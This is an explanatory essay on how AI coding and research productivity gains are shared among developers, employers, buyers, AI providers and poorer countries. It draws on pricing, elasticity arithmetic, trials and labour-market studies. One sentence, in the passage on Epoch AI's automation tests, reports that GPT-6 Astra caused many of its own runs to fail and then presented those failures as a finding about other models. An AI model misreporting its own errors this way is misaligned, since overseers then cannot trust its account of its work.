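# Who gains and who loses from AI productivity: software developers and countries that cannot afford compute

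## Who can gain and lose when coding and research are automated

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the work of writing software and a growing share of research. Economists call this a productivity gain, meaning that an hour of human work produces more. No economic law determines who receives the gain. It can go to software developers as higher pay or shorter hours, to their employers as profit, to customers as lower prices, or to the companies that sell AI as revenue. It can also go to people in other countries, and countries differ widely in how much AI their people and firms can afford.

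### Tokens, compute and agents

The AI systems behind these gains are mostly language models, programs that take in text and produce text, including computer code. Their makers charge by the token, which is a short word or part of one. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens of English at about 75 words, though the ratio can differ in other languages. Customers pay one rate for input tokens, the text that goes into the model, and usually a higher one for output tokens, the text that comes out. Many models also produce reasoning tokens, intermediate working that the customer never sees. OpenAI bills these as output, so a short answer can cost much more than its length suggests.

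AI models need compute to produce tokens. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run the models. A small firm can rent a model over the internet from a company that owns the compute. It can also use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines, and pay only for the machines. The most capable models available at a given time, called frontier models, mostly come from companies that do not release the files.

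An AI coding agent works through a task by itself in many steps, opening files, writing code, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. At each step the model reprocesses much of the earlier record, so the input accumulates. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used orders of magnitude more tokens than chat did, and that most of the cost came from input. One run could use thirty times as many tokens as another on the same task. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, which often peaked at an intermediate cost and fell in the most expensive runs. It is harder for an employer to predict what a piece of software will cost with an agent than with a person paid by the hour.

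AI companies sell tokens in two ways, the first of which is to charge for each token used. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, and $0.20 per million input tokens that the system has stored from an earlier step. If an agent reads 20 million tokens in an afternoon, 19 million of them from storage, and writes 200,000, the bill is about $20. Without the storage discount, it would be $168.

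The other way to pay is a subscription, with a flat monthly fee and a limit on use. In the summer of 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Pro plan cost $20 a month, while the metered price of the strongest model on that plan was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At the metered price, $20 would have bought 800,000 output tokens, with nothing left for input. The free plan does not include Anthropic's coding agent, and Pro subscribers have to buy extra credits to use Fable. The Max plan costs $100 a month and allows five times as much use as Pro. Who gains depends in large part on how such prices compare with incomes in poorer countries.

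### What coding agents can do in late 2026

*MirrorCode*, a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows how spending on tokens can replace hours of human work. The test asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, so that it gives the same output as the original. One target was gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken, took 14 hours and cost $251, and its version failed one of 2,001 tests. Assuming a 40-hour work week, that is about 40 cents to just over $3 for each human hour replaced.

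There are two reasons to discount this result a little. The models' training data probably included the original code, although Epoch AI's checks suggest that memorization does not explain most of the successes. More importantly, an existing program is an unusually exact specification of what the customer wants.

However, AI agents are quickly getting better at less clearly defined work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and when it came out in 2025, the best agents completed 2.5% of them acceptably. Anthropic reports 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026. In the company's own tests, Fable 5.2 worked for days on loosely defined engineering tasks and coordinated hundreds of subagents, each handling part of the job.

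In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether AI can do whole jobs. They gave the leading models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as they would mark an employee's. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, but the staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work these two produced. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the failures as a finding about the models under test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard.

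The research organisation METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, because the test has too few tasks that long to measure the best models. It also warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that an agent can automate a working day. The test tasks are tidy and self-contained, and the humans who set the times started without context, like a new hire, so they took longer than someone who has looked after the same software for years.

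### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A job consists of several tasks. A developer writes code, but also finds out what customers want, checks colleagues' work and responds to system failures at night. If writing code takes 16 hours of a 40-hour week and AI halves that time, the developer saves 8 hours, which is only a fifth of the week.

Economists define a job's AI exposure as the share of its tasks that current AI could do or speed up. The most cited figures come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023). For each task on the US Department of Labor's list of what people in each occupation do, human judges and GPT-4 assessed whether a language model would cut the time needed by at least half without lowering quality. By that measure, 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026)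 examines the 2023 paper's method and later use in detail.

Policy papers still cite those two percentages, although they describe the models of early 2023. Updating them is difficult. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues put the same questions to three newer models, the average exposure differed 3.6-fold. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix thinking with physical work. The American list of occupations also has no category for people who label data to train AI, many of them in poorer countries, so scores based on it leave them out.

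*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates exposure to AI for 141 countries, but describes its measure as "not a forecast of adoption, wages, or net employment losses". A high score is consistent with AI replacing a person's work on a task (automating use) or helping the person do it (complementary use). Averaging across tasks can also mislead, because one slow step that AI cannot speed up may hold back all the others. Pay may depend less on how many tasks AI takes than on which ones it leaves. Wages tend to rise if AI takes the easy half of a job, because fewer people can do the harder work that remains, whereas if it takes the hard half, more people can do the rest.

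A job's exposure to AI can also change over time. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the exposure of 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 by the tasks each one described. From the third quarter of 2023, the average exposure of advertised jobs fell below its starting level. Firms advertising fewer of the exposed jobs explain 52% of the fall, and firms rewriting the tasks inside similar jobs explain another 39%. A fixed score for "software developer" would have missed this rewriting. The timing is consistent with companies adopting AI but does not prove that AI caused the fall, and the tasks in an advertisement may differ from those the employee ends up doing.

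For that reason, some researchers have turned to usage records. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) separates measures of what AI could do from measures of what people do with it on a working platform. The two can differ, so a claim about exposed workers means little unless it is clear which kind of measure it uses.

### Following one saving through the economy

Suppose a piece of software used to take a developer 100 hours and now takes 50 hours plus $300 of tokens. If the developer's time costs $60 an hour, the cost of making the software falls from $6,000 to $3,300. The hourly rate and token bill are invented, though the token bill is close to that of the gotree run. The table shows four possibilities for who keeps the $2,700 saving.

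| What happens | Developer's pay | Employer's profit | Buyer's saving | AI provider's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer pays for 50 hours and keeps its price | −$3,000 | +$2,700 | $0 | +$300 |
| Rivals force the employer to pass on the saving | −$3,000 | $0 | +$2,700 | +$300 |
| The developer keeps the full fee and buys the tokens | −$300 | $0 | $0 | +$300 |
| The AI provider charges all that the employer will bear | −$3,000 | $0 | $0 | +$3,000 |

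Each row adds up to zero because the money only changes hands. The only thing added is 50 hours of the developer's time. If the developer can sell those hours elsewhere at the same rate, the $3,000 loss disappears and the economy produces more software, or more of something else, than before. If nobody wants them, the developer is still $3,000 worse off. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether buyers respond to cheaper software by ordering a lot more of it.

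The third row is the good outcome for developers, who earn $5,700 for half the work. It fits a freelancer on a fixed fee better than a salaried employee, and the gain lasts until the customer learns how long the job now takes. After that, competition determines how much of the gain developers keep as profit and how much goes to customers as lower prices.

Competition also limits the provider's gains in the fourth row. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* models a company whose premium model competes with a cheap open alternative. Customers who get little value from AI choose the cheap one, and the company's best response is to cut prices for those in the middle, who might otherwise leave. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than the version before it. But OpenAI points out that a lower price per token need not mean a lower bill, since models differ in how many tokens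 they use. Part of the provider's revenue also goes to chip makers and electricity suppliers.

Suppose the developer works in Kenya for a Kenyan firm, the buyer is German and the AI provider is American. Before AI, the whole $6,000 came into Kenya, where the government could tax it. In the second row, the German buyer keeps $2,700, the American provider collects $300, and $3,000 reaches Kenya. Kenya earns half as much from the job even though the developer now produces twice as much in an hour. In the first row, Kenya loses only the $300, but the pay the developer loses becomes profit for the firm's owner.

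The same arithmetic applies to research, except that much of it is not sold. A grant pays for a scientist's hours, and anyone can read the results for free. When AI halves the hours a project takes, the public may get twice as much research for the same grant, or the funder may cut the grant. A company laboratory can keep the gain for itself through patents or secrecy.

### Three kinds of inequality

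The Kenyan example shows that "who gains" covers several questions, and the answers can point in opposite directions.

Developers may gain unequally from AI, depending on their experience and whether they have the best tools. AI can narrow the gap in output between beginners and veterans. In a call-centre study that Murugan and colleagues cite, it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, and less experienced staff gained more. But beginners will benefit little from this if firms stop hiring them.

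The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, reflects inequality between workers and owners of capital. It could fall even while every developer gained equally from AI, if profits grew faster than pay.

What countries gain and lose depends partly on the compute divide, the gap between those that host or can afford AI compute and those that do not or cannot. It also depends on the work their people do. Murugan and colleagues find that office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Their exposure score ranges from 0.14 for Burundi to 0.37 for Luxembourg. A country where most people farm has fewer jobs that AI can disrupt and also fewer that it can speed up. But low exposure at home offers little protection when income comes from abroad. Money sent home from Russia equals 37% of Tajikistan's economic output, so AI's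 effect on jobs in Russia matters to Tajik families who may never use AI.

There are three competing views of how AI will affect developers. One is that cheaper software will increase demand so much that developers end up with more work. Another is that AI will take over codified knowledge, which can be learned from texts and is most of what beginners offer, and so raise the value of the tacit knowledge that experienced developers gain only through practice. The third is that the gains will go to the owners of AI models and compute, partly through the token bills that employers pay for each developer, while developers at every level lose bargaining power.

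## The view that cheaper software means more work for developers

The case that developers will gain from AI rests on three claims. AI lowers the cost of making software. Buyers want much more software at the lower price. And AI does only part of the work, so each extra product still takes some of a developer's time. If all three are true, developers spend fewer hours on each product but more hours in total.

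This view is a version of the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because steam power became worth using in more places. Programmers applied the idea to AI early. Willison (2024), who writes a widely read blog about programming, raised the possibility that code would become cheaper in a way that "massively increases the demand for custom solutions", and with it the demand for engineers.

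The economist Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, argues that cheaper software has meant more work for developers for decades. Better tools, such as automated testing and cloud computing, helped raise the output of the average American developer by 150% between 2003 and 2025, and the number of developers grew. Bessen writes that the result was "a flood of new products doing new things, and…more developers". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, published by AI as Normal Technology. If demand for code has a ceiling, they write, "we are nowhere near it", and they point out that a modern car already runs about a hundred million lines.

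Some companies that make this argument also profit from it. Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, published *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which suggests that elastic demand may explain why American developer employment reached a record in 2025. GitLab, which sells collaboration software for developers, also predicts more engineering. Willison (2026) advises being very skeptical of GitLab's prediction, because its business depends on the number of paying developers and its share price had halved in a year.

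### How much more software buyers must want

The argument turns on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose a piece of software costs $100 in developers' labour. With AI it costs $50 in labour and $10 in tokens, and competition pushes the price down to $60. If the elasticity is *e*, buyers now want 0.6^(−e) times as much software. Each piece takes half as much labour as before, so developer employment changes by this factor:

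0.5 × 0.6^(−e)

When the elasticity *e* is 1, buyers order 1.67 times as much software, but employment falls to 0.83 times its old level. When *e* is 2, they order 2.78 times as much, and employment rises to 1.39 times its old level. Employment stays the same if purchases double, which requires an elasticity of ln 2 ÷ ln(1/0.6), or about 1.36.

If tokens were free, the price would fall to $50 and the break-even elasticity would be exactly 1. The token bill raises the break-even elasticity because buyers are paying for something other than labour. Profit and costs that AI doesn't reduce, such as marketing, also raise it. For example, if employers keep half of the $40 saving, the price falls only to $80, and developers need an elasticity of 3.1 to avoid losing work.

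Narayanan and Kapoor call software highly "price elastic" but give no figure. Bessen does not estimate the elasticity either, but offers indirect evidence. Real software output in the United States grew by about 9.3% a year, while output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022. If prices fell as fast as productivity rose, and lower prices caused all of the growth in output, the elasticity would be 9.3 ÷ 3.9, or about 2.4, well above the break-even point. However, smartphones, faster internet connections and a larger economy would have increased demand for software even at constant prices. If they account for half of the growth, the elasticity is only about 1.2, and developers in the example lose work.

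Bessen also finds that output per developer grew faster from 2022 to 2025, at 6.0% a year. This fits the claim that AI is lowering costs, though Bessen describes such a short series as only suggestive. The data also give little indication of how buyers will respond to a much larger fall in price. In *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, Rutt thinks total employment may rise, but asks whether demand for software is sensitive to price and warns that many current developers could lose their jobs even if it does rise.

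### More code, but not yet more use

Developers and their AI agents are producing more code. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest site for storing and sharing it. Microsoft reports that developers uploaded changes to GitHub 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier, and created 21.3 million new repositories (project folders), 45% more. Developers usually propose a change to a shared project by opening a pull request, which asks colleagues to review and merge the change. GitHub counted 83,000 pull requests associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. By June, agents were opening more than 17 million a month, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), though many would never be merged.

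Finished products have increased much less evenly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) counts new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Releases on Google Play partly recovered after a long decline, while those on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

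But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have not found them.

This counts against the idea that buyers are waiting for any software that gets cheaper, but it is a weak test of how demand responds to price. Many apps are free, so users pay the same even when the apps cost less to make. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that most software engineers work inside companies that do not sell software. The marketplaces do not record what those engineers build. If a hospital commissioned a scheduling system because it could now afford one, it would add to demand for developers, but the system would not appear in any app store.

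### Why faster coding makes the other steps more valuable

The claim that people will still have work to do rests largely on the idea of a bottleneck. A team that can write ten changes a day but review only three will release three. Another reviewer would let the team release at least one more change a day, while another person writing code would not increase its output. Work on the slow step therefore becomes more valuable to the employer, and developers gain if they do that work.

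*Academia x Industry* (2026) estimates the size of the bottleneck from a 2019 study of 5,928 Microsoft developers, who spent about 44% of their time on coding and other tasks that AI could speed up. If AI makes those tasks ten times faster, the developers' output rises by a factor of only 1.66, and even if the tasks took no time at all, the factor would be 1.79. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the remaining work to the outer layers of a sandwich, with deciding what to build at one end and checking the result and taking responsibility for it at the other. Both require a deep understanding of the code and the business, which takes time to acquire.

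Demirer and colleagues tested this on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases (versions published for users) by only 20%. Adopters may have been about to get busier anyway, which could inflate these figures, but a paid GitHub subscription without AI features had no lasting effect in the same kind of comparison.

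Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 from the effects of an earlier tool, which only suggests code as the developer types. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, production needs the two in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies, and 0.25 is fairly close to that. With the values they chose, an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next step of production by at most 59%, and each later step would reduce the gain again. In their model, a 228% increase in lines of code produces a 9% increase in releases. The measured increase was 10%, but they fitted the model to these same data.

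Reviewers are under pressure elsewhere too. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the analytics company Faros AI found in 2025 that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer. The organisations did not release software more often or more reliably. The open-source project Ghostty now automatically closes pull requests from contributors whom no maintainer has vouched for. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), 82% of the professional engineers surveyed reported spending less time writing code, and the engineers' attention had shifted towards verifying it.

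The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton have studied what companies do with the time AI saves. Their data cover 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering work. Jellyfish reports that AI made coding faster without an apparent loss of quality, but that the companies did not ship significantly more features. So far, this is what we would expect if a bottleneck outside coding limited output.

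However, engineers did not move to the slow steps. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton used language models and other machine learning to sort about 17 million task descriptions. They counted a task as exposed to AI if it relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the particular company. Such tasks made up 54% of an engineer's monthly work before AI, and adoption raised the share by one percentage point. Employers seem to have used the time saved to assign more coding. This supports the claim that demand for code is strong but weakens the hope that AI will free developers for planning and design. Chen and Stratton warn that engineers may get fewer chances to show the judgement that leads to promotion. Their study covers GitHub Copilot and Cursor used as interactive assistants, so the pattern may differ for agents that work alone.

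### Compilers, cloth and bank tellers

Programming has been automated before. Compilers, which translate a readable programming language into machine instructions, took over much of what programmers did in the 1950s. Narayanan and Kapoor note that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL each raised prominent hopes that ordinary people would write their own programs. That did not happen, they argue, because making good decisions was harder than learning the syntax. The number of programmers employed in the United States grew from almost nothing in 1950 to millions.

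Such growth can end, as it did in textiles. Bessen points out that machines eliminated most of the labour in making cloth during the 19th century, but that textile employment still grew for more than a century because so many people bought the cheaper cloth. By the mid-20th century, people had enough cloth, so further price cuts brought few new sales and employment fell. In farming, price cuts stopped bringing many new sales much earlier, because people can eat only so much.

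Fortune (2026) gives two less encouraging cases in its discussion of the economist Torsten Slok's use of the Jevons argument. Cash machines did not increase bank teller employment in the long run, and accounting software destroyed many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew. The spreadsheet helps to explain the difference, because it took over the recalculating that clerks did by hand, but someone still had to decide what to calculate and what the answer meant.

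The same split exists within software. American labour statistics count programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's design, separately from software engineers, who also do much of the deciding and checking. The number of programmers has been shrinking for decades, and they earn much less than software engineers. The bottleneck argument is therefore more reassuring for people whose jobs already include the slow steps than for those who mostly write code.

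### If AI takes over the remaining steps

In all of these parallels, tools automated one part of a job and left the rest to people, but AI agents are already moving beyond writing code. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working without supervision raised the number of pull requests by 72%, but the number of commits, the smaller saved changes that make up a pull request, by only 34%. The agents were grouping changes into pull requests as well as writing the code. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as AI reaches later steps. The share of freelance projects that agents complete acceptably has risen rapidly since 2025, which also suggests that the gap will narrow.

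The earlier example shows how this could affect employment. In the table, the token bill stays at $10 for each piece of software while the labour falls.

| Labour per piece | Price | Software bought at *e* = 2 | Developer employment at *e* = 2 | Developer employment at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, without AI | $100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $50 | $60 | 2.8 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| $10 | $20 | 25 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
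| $2 | $12 | 69 | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| $0.50 | $10.50 | 91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

If the price elasticity of demand is 2, developer employment rises until labour costs as much as tokens, and then falls. Beyond that point, cutting labour barely lowers the price, so buyers order little more software while each order needs far fewer hours. Cheaper tokens would delay the fall. The fall would come sooner if demand became saturated, as it did for cloth, and it is generous to assume that the elasticity stays at 2 while purchases grow 25-fold. Growing developer employment today is therefore compatible with a steep fall later.

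Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect labour to shrink that far. They argue that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it to do so, and companies then compete on harder questions that still need people. They also want law and professional norms to keep humans accountable for software even if the technical barriers disappear. A developer would then supervise agents much as a crane operator supervises a crane. But requiring someone to be accountable does not determine how many people a company employs. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer's own advice to companies is to make teams smaller first and then move resources to the slow steps. Raymond and Dillon (2026) estimate in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that adopting Copilot cut firms' technical hiring by 36%.

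Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, predicts that cheaper code will lead to "more software, fewer developers". Schmidt argues that companies run short of good ideas before they run short of developers, and that restaurant owners, coaches and teachers will build much of the new software themselves. These builders may still need help, since Scientific American reports that engineers can end up helping co-workers whose AI-built programs are incomplete. But the help need not come from a developer. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent and spotted an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests.

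## The view that experienced developers gain and beginners lose

If the valuable parts of software work are deciding what to build and checking the result, developers who already do both should gain most from AI. Early studies of AI at work suggested the opposite. In the call-centre study, AI helped new staff more than experienced staff. If programming works the same way, beginners with AI can catch up with colleagues who have years of practice, and the pay gap between them should narrow.

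### Randomised trials with developers

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code as the developer typed. Chance decided who got Copilot first, so a later difference between the groups probably came from the tool. The researchers counted completed pull requests per week.

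| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture, in Southeast Asia | 320 | July to December 2023 | +18% | 19 points |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54% | 43 points |
| All three, after exclusions | 4,867 | | +26% | 10 points |

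The standard error measures the noise in an estimate, and the true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For the combined result, that range is about 6% to 46%. The figures also apply only to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it, and many who were offered it did not take it up. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Averaged over everyone offered Copilot at Microsoft and Accenture, whether or not they used it, the gain was under 5%, too small to distinguish from zero.

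Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Copilot raised the output of developers in junior grades by 21% to 40%, depending on the measure, and that of senior developers by 7% to 16%. The call-centre study would lead us to expect larger gains for juniors, but the estimates are so noisy that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Two of the six researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Part of the juniors' extra output also created more reviewing work for senior developers.

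In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test for METR on experienced developers. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not inflate the result by splitting their work into more pieces when using AI.

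Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning researchers had forecast time savings of nearly 40%. The developers had forecast 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Employers therefore have reason to give little weight to staff estimates of how much time AI saves them.

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026). Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since their ranges run from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%.

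METR thinks the true time savings are larger, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. METR now calls this trial method unreliable, but concludes that newer models speed developers up materially.

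The trials no longer support the idea that AI helps beginners and hinders experts, but they do not settle which group gains more. METR studied only experienced developers, and Cui and colleagues studied a tool that is now several generations old.

### Who uses AI to write code, and whose output rises

Daniotti et al. (2026) addressed that question in *Science* with far more people. They trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) from human-written ones. The human examples came mainly from 2018, before capable models existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote new code from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time. The team then ran it on 5 million Python functions from 160,097 GitHub developers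 between 2019 and 2024.

By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%.

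Daniotti et al. estimated the effect of AI use on output by comparing each American developer's quarterly commits with the same developer's commits at other times. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits on average. This whole gain came from experienced developers, who made 6.2% more commits, while the change among early-career developers was too small to distinguish from zero. Experienced developers also used AI to combine libraries (packages of reusable code) that they had not combined before. Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced developers understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes more quickly.

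This seems to contradict the Microsoft result, in which juniors gained more, but the difference may come from how the two studies define beginners. Someone new to GitHub may be a student whose code nobody reads, while a junior at Microsoft has passed a hiring process, receives tasks from a manager and has reviewers who catch errors. Perhaps AI increases beginners' output much more when someone else chooses and checks their work.

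The GitHub study was also not a randomised trial. Starting a demanding project may lead a developer both to take up AI and to write more code, which would make the estimated gains too large. Errors in classifying code would make them too small. The data end before coding agents spread, and they measure the number of commits but not their quality.

### Why helping beginners can reduce demand for them

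Even if beginners gain more from AI than senior developers do, employers may still hire fewer of them, as Raymond and Dillon found in the most code-heavy junior jobs at firms that adopted Copilot. That is because an employer compares a junior who has AI with a senior who also has it, not with a junior who lacks it.

In an invented example, a junior developer costs $40 an hour and a senior developer costs $100. A senior spends half an hour checking each small bug fix a junior writes.

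| | A junior makes the fix | A senior makes the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 hours of junior time and half an hour of senior time: $210 | 3 hours of senior time: $300 |
| With AI | 2 hours of junior time, half an hour of senior time and $5 of tokens: $135 | Half an hour of senior time and $10 of tokens: $60 |

Without AI, the firm gives the fix to the junior. With AI, the junior could do the fix twice as fast and for over a third less, but still loses the work because the senior hands it to an agent instead. Checking the agent's result takes the senior half an hour, the same as checking the junior's version, so the junior's two hours add nothing the firm needs. The junior would have to work for $2.50 an hour to match the agent's cost.

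A firm whose senior developers have no spare time would gladly pay someone to take over part of the checking, but that work requires judgement that beginners don't yet have.

### Why senior jobs are harder to take apart

A bug fix passes easily from a junior developer to an AI agent because it is a self-contained task. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model on this point, in which a job consists of two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do that task alone, leaving the worker with the other. Which happens depends on the cost of separating the tasks.

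The economists call a job a weak bundle when separating one of its tasks from the rest costs little. AI takes over that task, the job narrows, and workers lose if lower prices do not raise demand for the product enough. In a strong bundle, where separation costs a lot, AI makes the worker better at the whole job, and the worker keeps a share of the gains.

Much of a beginner's work in software is a weak bundle, meaning its tasks are easy to separate and hand to someone else. A written request describes the fault, automated tests show whether the change works, and it hardly matters who wrote the code. A senior developer who redesigns a payment system has to know what the finance department says it needs, what went wrong with the last version, and which other teams will have to change their own code. Handing the design to someone else would mean explaining all of this first. If payments later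 fail, the person who made the design choices is the one who can find the cause.

Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises a July 2026 talk in which Garicano listed what holds such bundles of tasks together. People may have to synchronise their actions, knowledge from one task may help with another, or a firm may be unable to tell which task produced the result. Colleagues also share what they know mainly with people they trust, and a firm needs someone to answer for a breach of contract or harm to a third party. Garicano's example is radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that machines would displace radiologists, but radiologists are now among the best-paid medical specialists, partly because they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

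The idea helps explain a puzzle in job advertisements. Wang and colleagues found that senior positions across the American economy have higher AI exposure on average than junior ones. A forecast based on exposure alone would predict a greater risk for senior workers. But if their exposed tasks are hard to separate from the rest of their work, AI is more likely to help them than replace them.

Bundling does not protect the person who used to do the separable part. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, presents a model in which bundling can preserve the top job and still eliminate the less expert role that used to include the automated task. The same happens in the bug-fix example, where the senior's job grows to include work that once justified hiring a junior.

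It is uncertain how long the protection will last. Garicano himself says that the main threat to workers is unbundling, because if coordination becomes easy, AI will do more of the tasks and leave little of the original jobs. Coding agents that work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents already do some of this coordination. He also says that economists lack good research on which bundles will survive. Until they can measure the strength of a bundle in advance, there is a risk of calling a job strongly bundled just because it still exists.

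### Codified knowledge, tacit knowledge and pay

A related argument contrasts codified knowledge, such as the contents of textbooks and public code, with tacit knowledge gained through practice. For example, a developer may know that one customer's invoices break whenever someone edits the tax module, or sense that a tidy design will be hard to change in a year.

Language models learn mostly from text, so they reproduce codified knowledge well. Recent graduates have learned from much the same texts. When AI can supply that knowledge for the price of some tokens, employers have less reason to pay a beginner for it. Employers still need someone who can tell whether the output suits their company and its systems, and AI gives that person more output to judge.

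METR's trials fit this account fairly well. In early 2025, AI slowed down developers who knew large, mature projects well, as we would expect if the models lacked knowledge that the developers carried in their heads. Less than a year later, after the tools had improved, ten of the same developers probably did similar work faster with AI, as we would also expect from this account.

But the improvement could also mean that the models are starting to learn what only experts used to know. Companies can also give AI agents access to tacit knowledge by recording meetings, design decisions and the reasons for past failures. Senior developers' advantage is then safest in work that depends on knowledge people don't write down or can't put into words.

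The effect on pay depends on whether AI takes over the easier or the harder tasks in a job. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in their 2025 paper *Expertise* that when automation removes the less expert tasks, pay rises and employment falls, and that the reverse happens when it removes the expert ones. They found both patterns in four decades of American data.

The same task can be expert work in one job and routine in another. Writing a correct function is routine for a senior developer, whose scarce skill is design, but it may be the only thing that sets a beginner apart from someone who cannot program. When AI automates this task, the senior's remaining work requires more expertise on average, and the beginner's requires less. The beginner also faces new competitors, such as a restaurant owner who builds an app with an agent.

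A gain for experienced developers may mean higher pay for fewer people, since some who qualify today will not meet the higher standard. For beginners, Autor and Thompson's argument implies low-paid jobs that many people can do, while the bug-fix example implies no jobs at all. The outcome depends on whether any part of the beginner's task still needs a person.

### Who becomes senior if firms stop hiring beginners?

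Every senior developer was once a beginner whose work someone else had to correct. A firm that replaces beginners with agents saves money now, but in ten years it may have nobody to check the agents' work.

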